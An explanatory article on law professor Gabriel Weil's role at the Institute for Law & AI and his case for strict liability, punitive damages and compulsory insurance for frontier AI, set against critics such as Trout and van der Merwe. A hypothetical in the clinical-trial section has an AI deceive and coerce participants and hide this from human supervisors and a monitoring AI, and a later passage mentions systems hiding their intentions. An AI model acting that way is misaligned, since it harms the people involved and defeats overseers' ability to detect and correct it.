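# Gabriel Weil's role at the Institute for Law & AI

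## Weil's post and the institute he belongs to

Gabriel Weil is an American law professor who works on legal liability for harm caused by AI. He is an Associate Professor at Touro University Law Center in New York and a Non-Resident Senior Fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank that studies the legal problems AI raises. His central claim is that companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, should pay for the harm those systems do, and that the prospect of paying should be the main thing that keeps the companies careful.

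He came to the subject from climate policy. LawAI's team page, *Prof Gabriel Weil*, lists earlier work for the Climate Leadership Council and for the White House Council on Environmental Quality. It also lists a law degree from Georgetown, a master's in environmental law from Pace, and a Northwestern degree in political science, physics and integrated science. According to his Lawfare author page, *Gabriel Weil*, he teaches environmental law, climate change, torts, and a course on law and AI at Touro.

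He also regularly advises legislators and sits on the board of Principles of Intelligence, an AI safety research organization formerly called PIBBSS. LawAI's page uses the old name, while Harvard, which hosted a talk by him in February 2026, used the new one. In January 2025 he also joined the board of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group.

### The legal terms

Weil's field is tort law, which lets people sue for money when they are wrongfully harmed. In an April 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he described torts as basically any civil wrong that isn't a breach of contract. Car accidents, medical malpractice and a punch in the face all count.

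A driver who hits a pedestrian ordinarily owes him money only if she was negligent, meaning she failed to take reasonable care. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that this inquiry is narrow in practice. A court will ask whether she was drunk, texting or speeding, but generally not whether her trip was worth the danger to other people, or whether she needed an SUV rather than a lighter car.

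Under strict liability, a driver who hits someone pays for the harm even if she was careful. Courts don't apply this rule to ordinary driving. They reserve it for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, which are uncommon and stay risky however careful people are. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

The choice between the two rules matters most before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the trip carries a one-in-10,000 chance of an injury that would cost $100,000. The expected cost is $10. Economists call it an externality because it falls on pedestrians, who have no part in the trip and get nothing out of it. A careful driver can ignore the $10 under negligence because she will never have to pay it. Strict liability makes her responsible for it, so a trip worth only $4 to her is no longer worth taking. Weil wants AI companies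 to make the same calculation before they release a system.

Lawsuits work well when harm is concentrated, so that a victim can identify who caused it. A car's exhaust does a tiny amount of harm to each of many people, and Weil told AXRP that a tax on gasoline or pollution may be a better tool for that kind of harm.

If the pedestrian wins, he gets compensatory damages for the harm he suffered, including his hospital bills, lost wages and pain. A court can add punitive damages to punish or deter. Current law requires malice or recklessness for these, so a driver who raced drunk past a school might face them, but one who was merely inattentive is unlikely to. Weil would also allow them when an AI system causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic.

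### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

LawAI started at Harvard Law School as the Legal Priorities Project, with a much wider brief. In *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project* (2020), the founders traced the idea to the school's effective altruism group in the fall of 2018. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and the founders applied that question to legal scholarship by asking which problems legal researchers should work on. Christoph Winter led the project, and the other founding members were Cullen O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett. Early funding came from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, in two rounds.

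To answer the question, they drew on longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is among the most important things people can do now. This led them to four areas: the governance of advanced AI, risks from synthetic biology, extreme climate risks, and the design of institutions.

Accounts of the founding year differ, but the institute appears to have begun in 2019 and been announced in 2020. LawAI's "about" page, *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, says Winter and Martínez met at Harvard and launched the project in 2019. The EA Forum's community-written reference entry, *Institute for Law and AI*, gives 2020. The launch post went up on August 30, 2020, but by then the founders had already raised money, registered a nonprofit, hosted a seminar at Harvard Law School and organized a summer fellowship. Winter also counts from 2019, writing in LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026)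 that the institute was entering its eighth year.

LawAI says only that, after looking into problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, its researchers became convinced that AI was the highest-priority legal challenge of the time and saw a clear gap in rigorous legal research on it. They gave up the other areas. The new name probably dates from the winter of 2023–24. A November 28, 2023 post indexed by EA Forum still linked to the project's old web address, and by February 7, 2024 the organization was advertising its summer fellowship under the name LawAI. Weil, a former climate specialist, seems to have joined just after the institute gave up climate work. His first articles on its site appeared half a year after the fellowship advertisement.

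LawAI now has three research teams:

- **US Law and Policy**, under Mackenzie Arnold, does applied work for current American debates. It has one workstream on the powers and procedures of regulators, one on computing hardware as a point of control, and one on liability and insurance.
- **EU Law** concentrates on how the EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models. Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety chapter of the code of practice that accompanies the Act, and the team is publishing a legal commentary on these rules with the University of Cambridge.
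- **Legal Frontiers** does the longer-range research. O'Keefe, now LawAI's Director of Research, describes its job as developing new legal paradigms for the largest problems he expects AI to cause. Its best-known idea is law-following AI, the proposal that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions.

Weil's work doesn't clearly belong to one team. Liability is a workstream of the US team, but in its annual report LawAI featured his paper *Instrument Choice in AI Governance* among the publications of Legal Frontiers.

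The institute's core team grew from 20 to 28 people during 2025, and it spent $5.1 million that year, about 71% of it on staff. The money comes from foundations and individual donors, whom LawAI does not name in the report. LawAI presents its reliance on philanthropy as a way to stay independent of commercial and political influence.

### What a Non-Resident Senior Fellow is

At most think tanks, a non-resident fellow contributes from outside while holding a main job elsewhere, as Weil does at Touro. LawAI gives his title on his team page and in the annual report but doesn't describe his duties, hours or pay, so the clearest guide to his role is how LawAI uses its other titles.

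LawAI's annual report lists Weil under "Research & Policy", where he is the only Non-Resident Senior Fellow. The same list includes Research Fellows, who are long-term staff, Research Scholars, and two Visiting Senior Fellows, the professors Peter Salib and Alan Rozenshtein. LawAI's job description *(Senior) Research Scholar (General Track)* describes the Research Scholar posts as one-year visiting roles, with salaries from $100,000 up to $154,000 for the senior grade.

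LawAI lists its twelve research affiliates separately. Most are academics, and LawAI identifies each by an outside job but Weil by his title at the institute. One affiliate, Yonathan Arbel, is a law professor at the University of Alabama who also writes on liability and AI. His team page, LawAI's *Prof Yonathan A. Arbel*, gives his title as Senior Research Affiliate, so a professorship elsewhere doesn't determine which title a person gets. Weil's placement outside this list suggests that LawAI regards him as closer to its research team than the affiliates are, though it doesn't show that he is an employee. It is less clear how his position differs from those of the two visiting fellows, though a visiting post normally runs for a fixed term and a non-resident one need not.

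Weil's starting date at LawAI is uncertain by about a year. When Daniel Filan interviewed him for AXRP in April 2024, he introduced Weil as an assistant professor at Touro who worked mainly on climate law, and did not mention LawAI. By August, two of Weil's articles were on the institute's site, but this is weak evidence that he had joined, because LawAI also publishes people who are not fellows. For example, its publication list for April 2026 includes a research article by Cecil Abungu, a Cambridge doctoral student who is one of the institute's twelve affiliates.

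The earliest exactly dated document that puts Weil under the institute's name is from April 8, 2025, when he and Arnold submitted comments on a draft report about frontier AI by a working group advising California. The heading of Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, gives their names, without titles, followed by "Institute for Law & AI".

The full title appears in AI Frontiers' *Gabriel Weil*, the author note for an article of June 12, 2025. Editors can revise such notes later, but Nathan Labenz also introduced Weil as a senior fellow at the institute when he hosted *Liability for AI Harms*, a July 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. CAIP's *Gabriel Weil*, an undated biography, also gives the full title and must date from January 2025 or later, because it mentions his joining CAIP's board that month.

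Weil therefore most likely became a fellow between April 2024 and June 2025, and probably before he signed the California comments. The start of that range is less certain than the end, because a biography or a host may have left out a fellowship he already held.

### What he has published there

Five publications by Weil appeared on LawAI's site between August 2024 and June 2025. The first two were *The limits of liability* (2024), a short post on problems lawsuits can't fix, such as the underfunding of safety research or the conduct of governments, and *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), a reply to three scholars who had given tort law a secondary role. In November, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) published *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, a longer report on liability and insurance markets, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also released.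 LawAI posted the California comments in April 2025 and Weil's defense of state liability law against a proposed federal moratorium in June.

| Date on LawAI's site | Publication | LawAI's label | Other outlet | Notice that the views are the authors' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | *The limits of liability* | Blog Post | None named | No |
| August 2024 | *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* | Commentary | Lawfare (first) | No |
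| November 2024 | *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, with six co-authors | Policy Report | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, November 19, 2024 | None beside the abstract |
| April 2025 | California comments, with Mackenzie Arnold | Commentary | Submitted to the working group, April 8, 2025 | Yes |
| June 2025 | *The Case for AI Liability* | Blog Post | AI Frontiers (first), June 12, 2025 | No |

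According to the notice on the California comments, Weil and Arnold speak only for themselves, and the institute does not necessarily share their opinions. In its annual report a year later, LawAI counted the same comments, described as feedback on liability and insurance, among its own activities for 2025. It wrote that "we submitted feedback to the Working Group" and added that it was satisfied with the final report. The two statements can both be true, since an organization can take credit for its people's work without adopting every argument in it, but a reader who saw only the annual report would take the comments for an institutional submission.

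The other pieces have no notice, but that doesn't make them institute positions either. Weil wrote the three solo pieces in the first person, and two of them were reprints.

LawAI labels its more scholarly output "Research Article", and none of these five has that label. Weil's long academic papers are on SSRN, a repository where scholars post drafts, and LawAI's annual report refers readers there for *Instrument Choice in AI Governance*. As of May 2026, the twelve newest items in LawAI's publication list, which go back to January, include nothing by him.

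Meanwhile, Weil was publishing elsewhere. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, which he wrote with Daniel Reti for AI Frontiers, appeared on January 28, 2026 and proposes catastrophe bonds to cover extreme AI risks. His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, published in the online journal Just Security on October 30, 2026, calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

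## The 2024 dispute over tort law and regulation

In May 2024, three researchers wrote in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, that tort law can help govern frontier AI but shouldn't be the main tool. Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung were from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit based in Oxford, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They cited a paper Weil had posted that January. Weil worried that readers would take the citation to mean he agreed with the article, and he published a reply in August.

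### Tort law as a gap-filler

American tort law already covers AI companies, because the duty of reasonable care applies to everyone. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a company that tests its model by asking it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages machines around the world. The company could be liable for careless containment even without any law specific to AI.

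They want lawsuits to fill the gap until the United States has real regulation of frontier AI, and to continue afterward. Many courts are harder to lobby than one agency, and the prospect of damages gives companies another reason to obey rules that regulators can't easily check. But if forced to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation.

Their reasons mostly concern cases that lawsuits miss. If a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Election interference does damage that courts don't normally compensate. Precedents also come slowly, because most cases settle and the rest can take years.

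A bigger problem is that a company can't pay out more than it has. Once a possible disaster would bankrupt it, a disaster ten times worse wouldn't increase what it stands to lose. The paper also predicts a kind of winner's curse, in which the companies that most underestimate their own risks release the most systems. Regulation could require those companies to take precautions whatever they believed.

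### Why Weil puts liability first

Weil starts from the externality described earlier, which is that AI companies take risks that fall mostly on other people. The textbook remedies are a tax on the harmful activity or liability for the harm. A tax suits carbon dioxide because every ton does about the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. Asked on the AXRP podcast about taxing AI in the same way, Weil answered that two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and that victims can often tell which system harmed them.

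He also doubts that regulators know what to require. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so an agency can require companies to follow established practices but not to discover new ones. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for better methods, or to wait until they exist. In the reply, Weil adds that companies facing liability would probably do what the most clearly worthwhile rules would require anyway. That leaves regulators to decide on the marginal rules, where they are most likely to be too strict or too lax.

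Weil accepts that existing tort law fails for very large harms. He calls a risk uninsurable when it could cause a catastrophe so large that no court award could be collected, because the company would go bankrupt or the courts would no longer be working. On AXRP he put the largest current insurance policies at around $10 billion, although his paper had used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and let a company raise it by showing that it could buy more coverage.

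In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposed punitive damages that "pull forward" the liability for a catastrophe into earlier cases, where the company can still pay. These are cases of modest harm that could easily have been catastrophic.

### The clinical trial

Weil's main example is an AI system that a company puts in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

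Suppose 100 victims each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which Weil would divide among the victims as punitive damages of $20 million each.

The result depends heavily on the probability. If the jury had believed an expert who put the risk ten times lower, the punitive damages would also have been ten times lower:

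| | 0.2% chance of catastrophe | 0.02% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the catastrophe | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Punitive damages per victim | $20 million | $2 million |
| Punitive damages as a multiple of compensation | 200 | 20 |
| Total bill, including compensation | $2.01 billion | $210 million |

Weil gives the general formula in a post for technical researchers, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

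S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected cost of the uninsurable harm, $2 billion in the example. CP is that plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total expected harm of the kind a company can pay for. In the example, CP/CT is one hundredth, so S is $20 million.

The last fraction is meant to stop companies from gaming the rule. A company could prevent this scandal by having a person phone every volunteer, but the system would be as deceptive as before. Weil therefore asks how much the catastrophic risk would fall if the company took precautions against the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all compensable harms, so the largest awards go to injuries whose prevention would also do the most to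 prevent a catastrophe.

The example works only if the trial was certain to go wrong. Suppose that when the company launched the system there was a one-in-four chance of this scandal and no chance of any other warning shot. The company would expect to pay a quarter of $2 billion, or $500 million, for a risk that costs everyone else $2 billion. For the company to expect to pay the full $2 billion, the court would have to award $8 billion when the scandal did happen.

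The formula produces that figure if CT means the harm expected at launch, which would be $2.5 million. But Weil suggests that courts could count the harm the system actually did, which is $10 million. That shortcut charges companies too little whenever a warning shot was not certain to happen.

### Could a court award it?

In the clinical trial, the company presumably thought the system was safe, so it may not have shown the malice or recklessness that punitive damages currently require. Weil replies that this requirement doesn't fit what he sees as the main purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough.

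A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, law and economics scholars at Stanford and Harvard, made an economic version of this argument decades ago. They said punitive damages should make up for the wrongdoers who escape being sued, but courts didn't adopt the idea. Weil told AXRP that he expects courts to ignore him too. He thinks litigants should still try, because even one state's agreement would help a lot, but he mostly looks to legislatures. He says statutes that change tort law almost always make suing harder, but he hopes alarm about AI will eventually make liability look moderate compared with a ban or a pause.

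The Constitution is a separate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy due process. The multiple in Weil's example is 200, and even the lower estimate gives 20. A milder warning shot makes the problem worse. If the trial had injured ten people instead of 100, punitive damages would still have been $2 billion, but the multiple would have risen to 2,000.

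Weil points out that some precedents support punitive damages that are high multiples of compensatory damages. He also thinks a statute could address much of the Supreme Court's concern about fairness, since companies would know the rule before they acted. He seems right that a statute would give notice, but a legislature can't waive the due process clause, so companies could still challenge the size of an award.

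To estimate the risk, Weil suggests listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and testing, for each one, whether the system is capable of it and how likely it would be to do it. The total expected harm is a minimum estimate, because the list will be incomplete. He wants the estimate a reasonable person would have made when the system was deployed, given what the company knew or should have known.

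In the reply, Weil argues that regulators face the same problem earlier and with less information, whereas a jury has seen the system fail. His own rule limits that advantage, because jurors aren't supposed to raise their estimate of the probability merely because an accident happened. They can use the accident only to help identify which dangers to examine and what the company should have known. Regulators also don't always need such a precise estimate. An agency can require an inexpensive safety test if it knows only that the risk is substantial, while under Weil's formula a tenfold error in the risk estimate changes what the company owes by the same factor.

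Existing law in almost every state also provides no damages for what a life was worth to the person who lost it, though relatives can sue for their own losses. Weil told AXRP that, taken literally, this would put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. He doubts that any court persuaded by the rest of his argument would accept that result, but he would like legislatures to change the law.

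### Trout's objections

Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, published the most direct criticism of the punitive damages proposal in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). He objects that the proposal is unprecedented, might violate due process, and would require a change across all of tort law. Trout thanks Weil for feedback on the paper, and Weil concedes most of these points. The closest earlier proposal Weil discussed on AXRP was a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed raising punitive damages according to a checklist of dangerous features. Weil also agrees that courts would find it strange to change the rule for AI alone, although a legislature could do so.

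Trout also doubts that courts can find harms that are reliably correlated with catastrophes. He argues that their estimates would vary widely from case to case, giving companies such a noisy signal that they might rather spend money on lawyers than on safety. Weil had already addressed noisy estimates on AXRP, where he said that juries don't have to be accurate in each case as long as their errors don't lean in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

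Weil's answer is weaker when the awards are this big. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, a company is worth $2 billion, and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $4 billion. The average award is correct, but the company can never pay more than $2 billion, so it expects to pay only $1 billion. Random errors therefore weaken the deterrent even when they are unbiased. An insurance requirement would help, but only up to the amount insurers will cover. Weil doesn't seem to have answered the point about lawyers.

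Trout would have the government act as the insurer. Every developer above a certain scale would pay a fee for each training run, based on how much computing power the run used and how dangerous experts think systems of that scale are. The experts would include the developers, and a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers by paying people whose answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The fees would help fund safety research.

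Companies would know what they owed before anything went wrong, an advantage over waiting for a lawsuit. But Trout himself says the fee amounts to a tax, and Weil's objection to taxing AI by size applies to it, because a careful company and a careless one would pay much the same for training systems of the same scale. Weil wants the cost to fall on misaligned systems, those that don't do what their developers intended, and calls this a "misalignment tax."

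### Strict liability

Besides punitive damages, Weil proposes strict liability for training and deploying frontier AI systems, so that victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. To prove negligence, they would have to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and that would have prevented the injury. If nobody knows how to make the system safe, there may be no such precaution.

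Product liability has the same weakness, despite its reputation for being strict. Weil explained on The Cognitive Revolution that a plaintiff claiming a design defect usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Software also often doesn't count as a product.

Weil thinks asking courts to treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity is a modest request, since they would be applying an existing doctrine to a new activity. But he doesn't expect them to do it unprompted. Van der Merwe and his co-authors agree that frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but warn that courts rarely add to the list of such activities and typically don't apply strict liability to makers of dangerous objects that have left their control.

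Their main worry is that strict liability would discourage innovation. A system might be worth $100 million to its developer and $300 million to everyone else, with expected harms of $200 million. Society would gain $200 million from its release, but a developer that paid for all the harm and collected only its own share of the benefit would lose $100 million, so it wouldn't release the system. Weil would subsidize the benefit through grants, tax credits or prizes rather than let companies leave the harm to others. This is sound in principle, but it relies on the government to estimate the benefits, even though Weil doesn't trust it to work out the right safety rules.

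Weil also argues that strict liability is easier to administer because courts needn't decide what reasonable care is in a highly technical field. He writes that his opponents acknowledge that only strict liability pushes companies to look for new safety measures. They actually conceded only that strict liability gives especially clear incentives to do more than regulation requires, and they wrote that negligence can do this too, for instance by holding companies to industry standards. Weil can fairly reply that following a standard is different from improving on it.

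In February 2026 the torts scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule can cover AI. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the application and the type of harm. They think conventional tort law can handle many AI cases with little change, including those involving chatbots and self-driving cars, because a court can judge whether conduct or a design was reasonable without examining the system's inner workings.

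Weil's position is closer to Abraham and Sharkey's than it first appears. He is mainly concerned with harm to third parties, and less with changing how companies treat their own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Strict liability for frontier systems could be one of the several rules Abraham and Sharkey have in mind. Weil disagrees with them mainly about which cases a reasonableness standard can handle, since he thinks it fails when nobody knows a safe design.

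Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that broad strict liability would duplicate the coverage many people already have for their injuries. The people the rule is meant to protect could end up worse off if the extra insurance cost them more than the added safety was worth. This objection is serious for everyday injuries, but it has less force against Weil's argument about frontier AI, which rests on preventing catastrophes that ordinary insurance couldn't cover.

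### Insurance and the nuclear model

The third part of the proposal is compulsory liability insurance, with the required coverage rising as a system's potentially dangerous capabilities grow. A company could deploy the system only if it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to cover itself. Weil offers this as an answer to the winner's curse, because an executive who dismisses the danger would still have to persuade an insurer, whose business depends on not underestimating it.

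Weil admits that the insurance requirement is partly regulation. On AXRP he described a regulator who would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the required coverage accordingly, instead of granting or denying a license. The government would still have to judge the danger in advance, but it wouldn't have to know how to reduce it. Weil discussed insurance again in the comments he and Arnold sent to California in 2025.

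Weil's last point against the Lawfare authors concerns nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but caps their liability, leaving the public to bear the rest of the risk. Weil rejects this model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they don't need the threat of unlimited liability. They have no such rules for frontier AI, and a cap would remove the incentive for safety where it matters most. He presents this as a disagreement with the three authors, but they mention the Act only as an example of a statute that changed the common law.

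Trout does defend the nuclear model in a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). The paper proposes that developers alone should be strictly liable for catastrophic AI accidents, up to a cap, and should have to insure against them. Trout points out that a company's wealth already limits what it can pay, so a cap set well above that and backed by insurance would increase the money available. He also expects insurers to inspect developers and fund safety research, as they have done in the nuclear industry.

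Trout doubts that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make companies more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less. Weil would count that as a benefit in some cases, because he wants companies to hold back a system when its risks exceed its value. Both support strict liability, compulsory insurance, and making companies pay for their worst risks. They disagree about the cap and about how to charge for risks too large to insure. Trout prefers a government fee paid in advance, while Weil prefers punitive damages after a warning shot.

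### What liability can't do

Weil sets out the weaknesses of his own approach in *The limits of liability*. Safety research is a public good because companies can use each other's discoveries without paying, so even a company that pays for all its harms will do too little of it. Weil suggests prizes, subsidies and philanthropy. He also accepts the Lawfare authors' point that lawsuits won't do much about misinformation or election interference.

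Some harms are too remote from their causes for a court to assign liability. If Meta released a model openly and terrorists modified it to build a bioweapon, Meta could plausibly be liable. But if the release helped Chinese companies catch up, OpenAI hurried in response, and its next system hurt people, nobody could realistically hold Meta responsible. Weil concludes in the reply that open releases may need direct regulation.

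Companies might also move to countries with weaker liability rules. Weil proposes a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts it is feasible. Governments are even harder to influence through liability, because they can often refuse to be sued and their officials respond more to politics than to damages. Liability would therefore be much less effective if a government took over the leading AI companies.

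Weil's most damaging concession is that companies have no punitive damages to fear if they expect a system either to work well or to cause a catastrophe, with little chance of anything in between. He sees no strong reason to expect this, but told AXRP that he doesn't know how likely different kinds of harm are. His proposal doesn't need any warning shots to happen, provided companies believe that a dangerous system would probably cause a small accident first. That belief is hardest to justify for a system capable enough to hide its intentions until it could do great damage, which is the case that worries safety researchers most.

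*The limits of liability* mentions a "forthcoming article" arguing that liability should be the centerpiece of AI governance. This was almost certainly the Lawfare reply, which makes that argument and uses nearly the same words in its title. A longer law review version does not seem to have appeared.

Weil hasn't changed the main parts of the proposal since. On February 27, 2026, he gave a talk at Harvard Law School under almost the same title as his January 2024 paper. Harvard Law School's announcement, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists strict liability, insurance requirements that scale with dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and presents liability as the "central pillar" of AI governance.

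## Policy work on insurance, state law and AI agents

### The comments to California

California's working group on frontier AI suggested in its draft report that encouraging companies to buy insurance might lead them to bear the costs they impose on other people. Weil and Arnold replied in April 2025 that insurance can't do this without liability, because a liability policy pays only what its holder owes.

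Suppose a company's system has a 1% chance each year of doing $500 million of harm to outsiders. If the company must pay for that harm, an insurer will charge about $5 million a year to cover it, plus its own costs. A safety measure that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk would cut the premium by $2.5 million, so the company has a reason to adopt it. If victims can't sue, the insurer expects no claims, the premium falls to almost nothing, and the safety measure saves the company no money. Weak liability can also leave the company without a financial reason to adopt the measure. If victims would win only a quarter of the time, the premium is $1.25 million and the measure saves $625,000, which is less than it costs.

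Requiring companies to buy insurance doesn't solve this, because the policies would cover liability the companies never face. Weil and Arnold list several ways companies could escape liability: gaps in existing law, new immunities, federal pre-emption, or underenforcement. They asked the group to pair insurance with clear liability rules, especially for harm to people who don't use the product. A legislature could instead make insurers pay victims directly, regardless of fault, but that would effectively be a form of liability.

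The draft said little else about liability and described the courts mainly as where oversight ends up when other rules are unclear. Weil and Arnold wanted the group to call liability a promising tool. They argue that it suits a field where people disagree about the danger, since a company pays only if harm occurs, and pays more if the harm is worse. Rules that apply before any harm occurs impose costs whether or not the danger is real, so adopting them requires more agreement about how large it is.

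Weil and Arnold also make concessions to people who worry about excessive litigation. They would let developers, users and the firms in between settle by contract who pays for what, or waive their claims against each other. Outsiders would keep their right to sue because they never had a chance to bargain. Weil and Arnold also accept that there may be a case for limiting liability in fields such as health care, where patients are often harmed even when everyone takes proper care, and courts may blame the wrong people.

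Their argument is weakest on extreme risks, where they say the case for liability is particularly strong. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs far more than the company is worth, and the comments include no request for the punitive damages that Weil designed to deal with this, or for strict liability. Weil's 2024 paper on both appears only among the supporting documents, so the joint submission is a good deal more modest than his own proposals.

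Some commentators had proposed a safe harbor that would protect companies from lawsuits if they disclosed safety information and let outsiders evaluate their models. Weil and Arnold asked the group to warn against this. A company can already tell a jury that it followed good practice, and the jury may count that in its favor, but a safe harbor would make compliance decisive. A company that had published its safety plan and passed its evaluations would then gain little by fixing a danger that neither covered.

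In their final comment, Weil and Arnold turn to Weil's old field and dispute the draft's claim that independent risk assessments could have led fossil fuel companies to behave better. They answer that climate science has been reasonably clear for decades, but this did not change the companies' incentives because they still paid nothing for the damage from burning fuel. They think a carbon price would have changed those incentives, and that liability is the nearest equivalent for AI.

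The draft also cited the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, for its estimate that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of global GDP a year. Weil and Arnold point out that the estimate was based on governments choosing the cheapest policies, such as carbon pricing, which most have been reluctant to do. This is also a problem for their own case, since politicians who are reluctant to make polluters pay may be just as reluctant to make AI companies pay. Liability has the advantage that tort law already exists, but most of the reforms Weil wants would need new statutes.

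The working group published its final report in June 2025. LawAI was satisfied with the report, but that doesn't show that the group adopted any of the four suggestions. California's legislature then passed SB 53, a transparency law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it creates no new liability for harm their models cause.

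### Do insurers make companies safer?

Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts, argued on LawAI's site that California chose correctly. The institute has therefore published both Weil's case for liability and a case against relying on it. Schwarcz and Wolff had already set out their doubts in an August 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, which draws its lessons from cybersecurity. The comparison is apt because insurers in both fields have to price a technology that changes quickly, which makes past losses a poor guide to future ones.

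Schwarcz had also argued in 2022, with Kenneth Abraham, that insurers often fail to make their customers safer. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) summarizes the evidence for this view. Insurers have underpriced risks to win business, failed to coordinate with each other, and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. But some insurers have also enforced safety codes, audited their customers, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation.

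Trout tries to explain why insurance reduces harm in some cases but not others. The difficulty is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay. If the company in the earlier example paid a fixed premium of $5 million, halving the risk would save it nothing. The safety measure would be worth buying only if the insurer noticed it and lowered the premium. Insurance therefore makes the public safer only when the insurer's inspections, conditions and discounts outweigh the carelessness coverage encourages.

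Trout argues that insurance can add more when companies would otherwise take too little care. They may do so because they couldn't pay for the worst accidents, are racing competitors for market share, or have founders who are too optimistic. Insurance adds less for small risks and for products that injure their own buyers, because the market already punishes the seller.

He finds all three problems among frontier AI developers, especially with catastrophic risks, but he doesn't expect the insurance market to correct them on its own. Ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophes. He proposes that the government require coverage only for catastrophic risks, and design the requirement so that a single specialized insurer forms to cover the few major developers. Ideally this would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for disasters caused by the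 others, so it would want the others inspected. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, because the developer would still bear the risk itself.

This partly answers Schwarcz and Wolff. A single insurer has no rival to undercut, and with only a few customers it could get to know each one well. But it would still have to price events that have never happened. Trout addresses that objection with case studies of how insurers have priced cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism risks. A mutual's owners might also prefer low premiums to strict inspections.

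Trout's paper gives some support to Weil and Arnold's main point to California, because it treats insurance as an addition to liability. He thinks insurance works best when the law doesn't require proof of fault or makes one party solely liable. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which gives him a professional interest in the subject, though he writes that the firm did not fund the research. He thanks Schwarcz, Weil and Arnold for their help and cites Weil's forthcoming article on insuring and reducing AI risk, *Overcoming Judgment-Proofness*.

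### Frazier and the moratorium on state laws

In spring 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on a wide range of state AI regulations. Kevin Frazier, an AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, defended the moratorium in AI Frontiers, and Weil published a reply there in June.

According to Weil, Frazier feared that each state would write its own liability rules, and that this patchwork would slow innovation and hurt smaller developers most. He also thought it was too early to rely on tort law because society hasn't settled what it expects of AI, and he doubted that judges and state governments had the expertise to apply liability consistently.

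Weil agrees that governments know little about managing AI risk. As in his Lawfare reply, he takes this as a reason to rely on liability, which lets companies choose their own precautions.

Weil responds to concerns about a patchwork of state laws by arguing that liability varies less between states than regulation does. A negligence claim has the same basic elements everywhere: duty, breach, causation and damages. He says strict liability avoids the problem entirely because it prescribes no precautions, so companies don't have to follow different instructions in each state.

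That is right about compliance but too strong about cost. States differ in what damages they allow, and some might adopt strict liability for AI while others kept negligence. A developer selling nationwide would owe different amounts for the same accident depending on where it happened. It could estimate its total exposure, which is easier than following 50 rulebooks, but that exposure is harder for a small company to absorb than for a large one. Weil doesn't answer Frazier's point about smaller developers.

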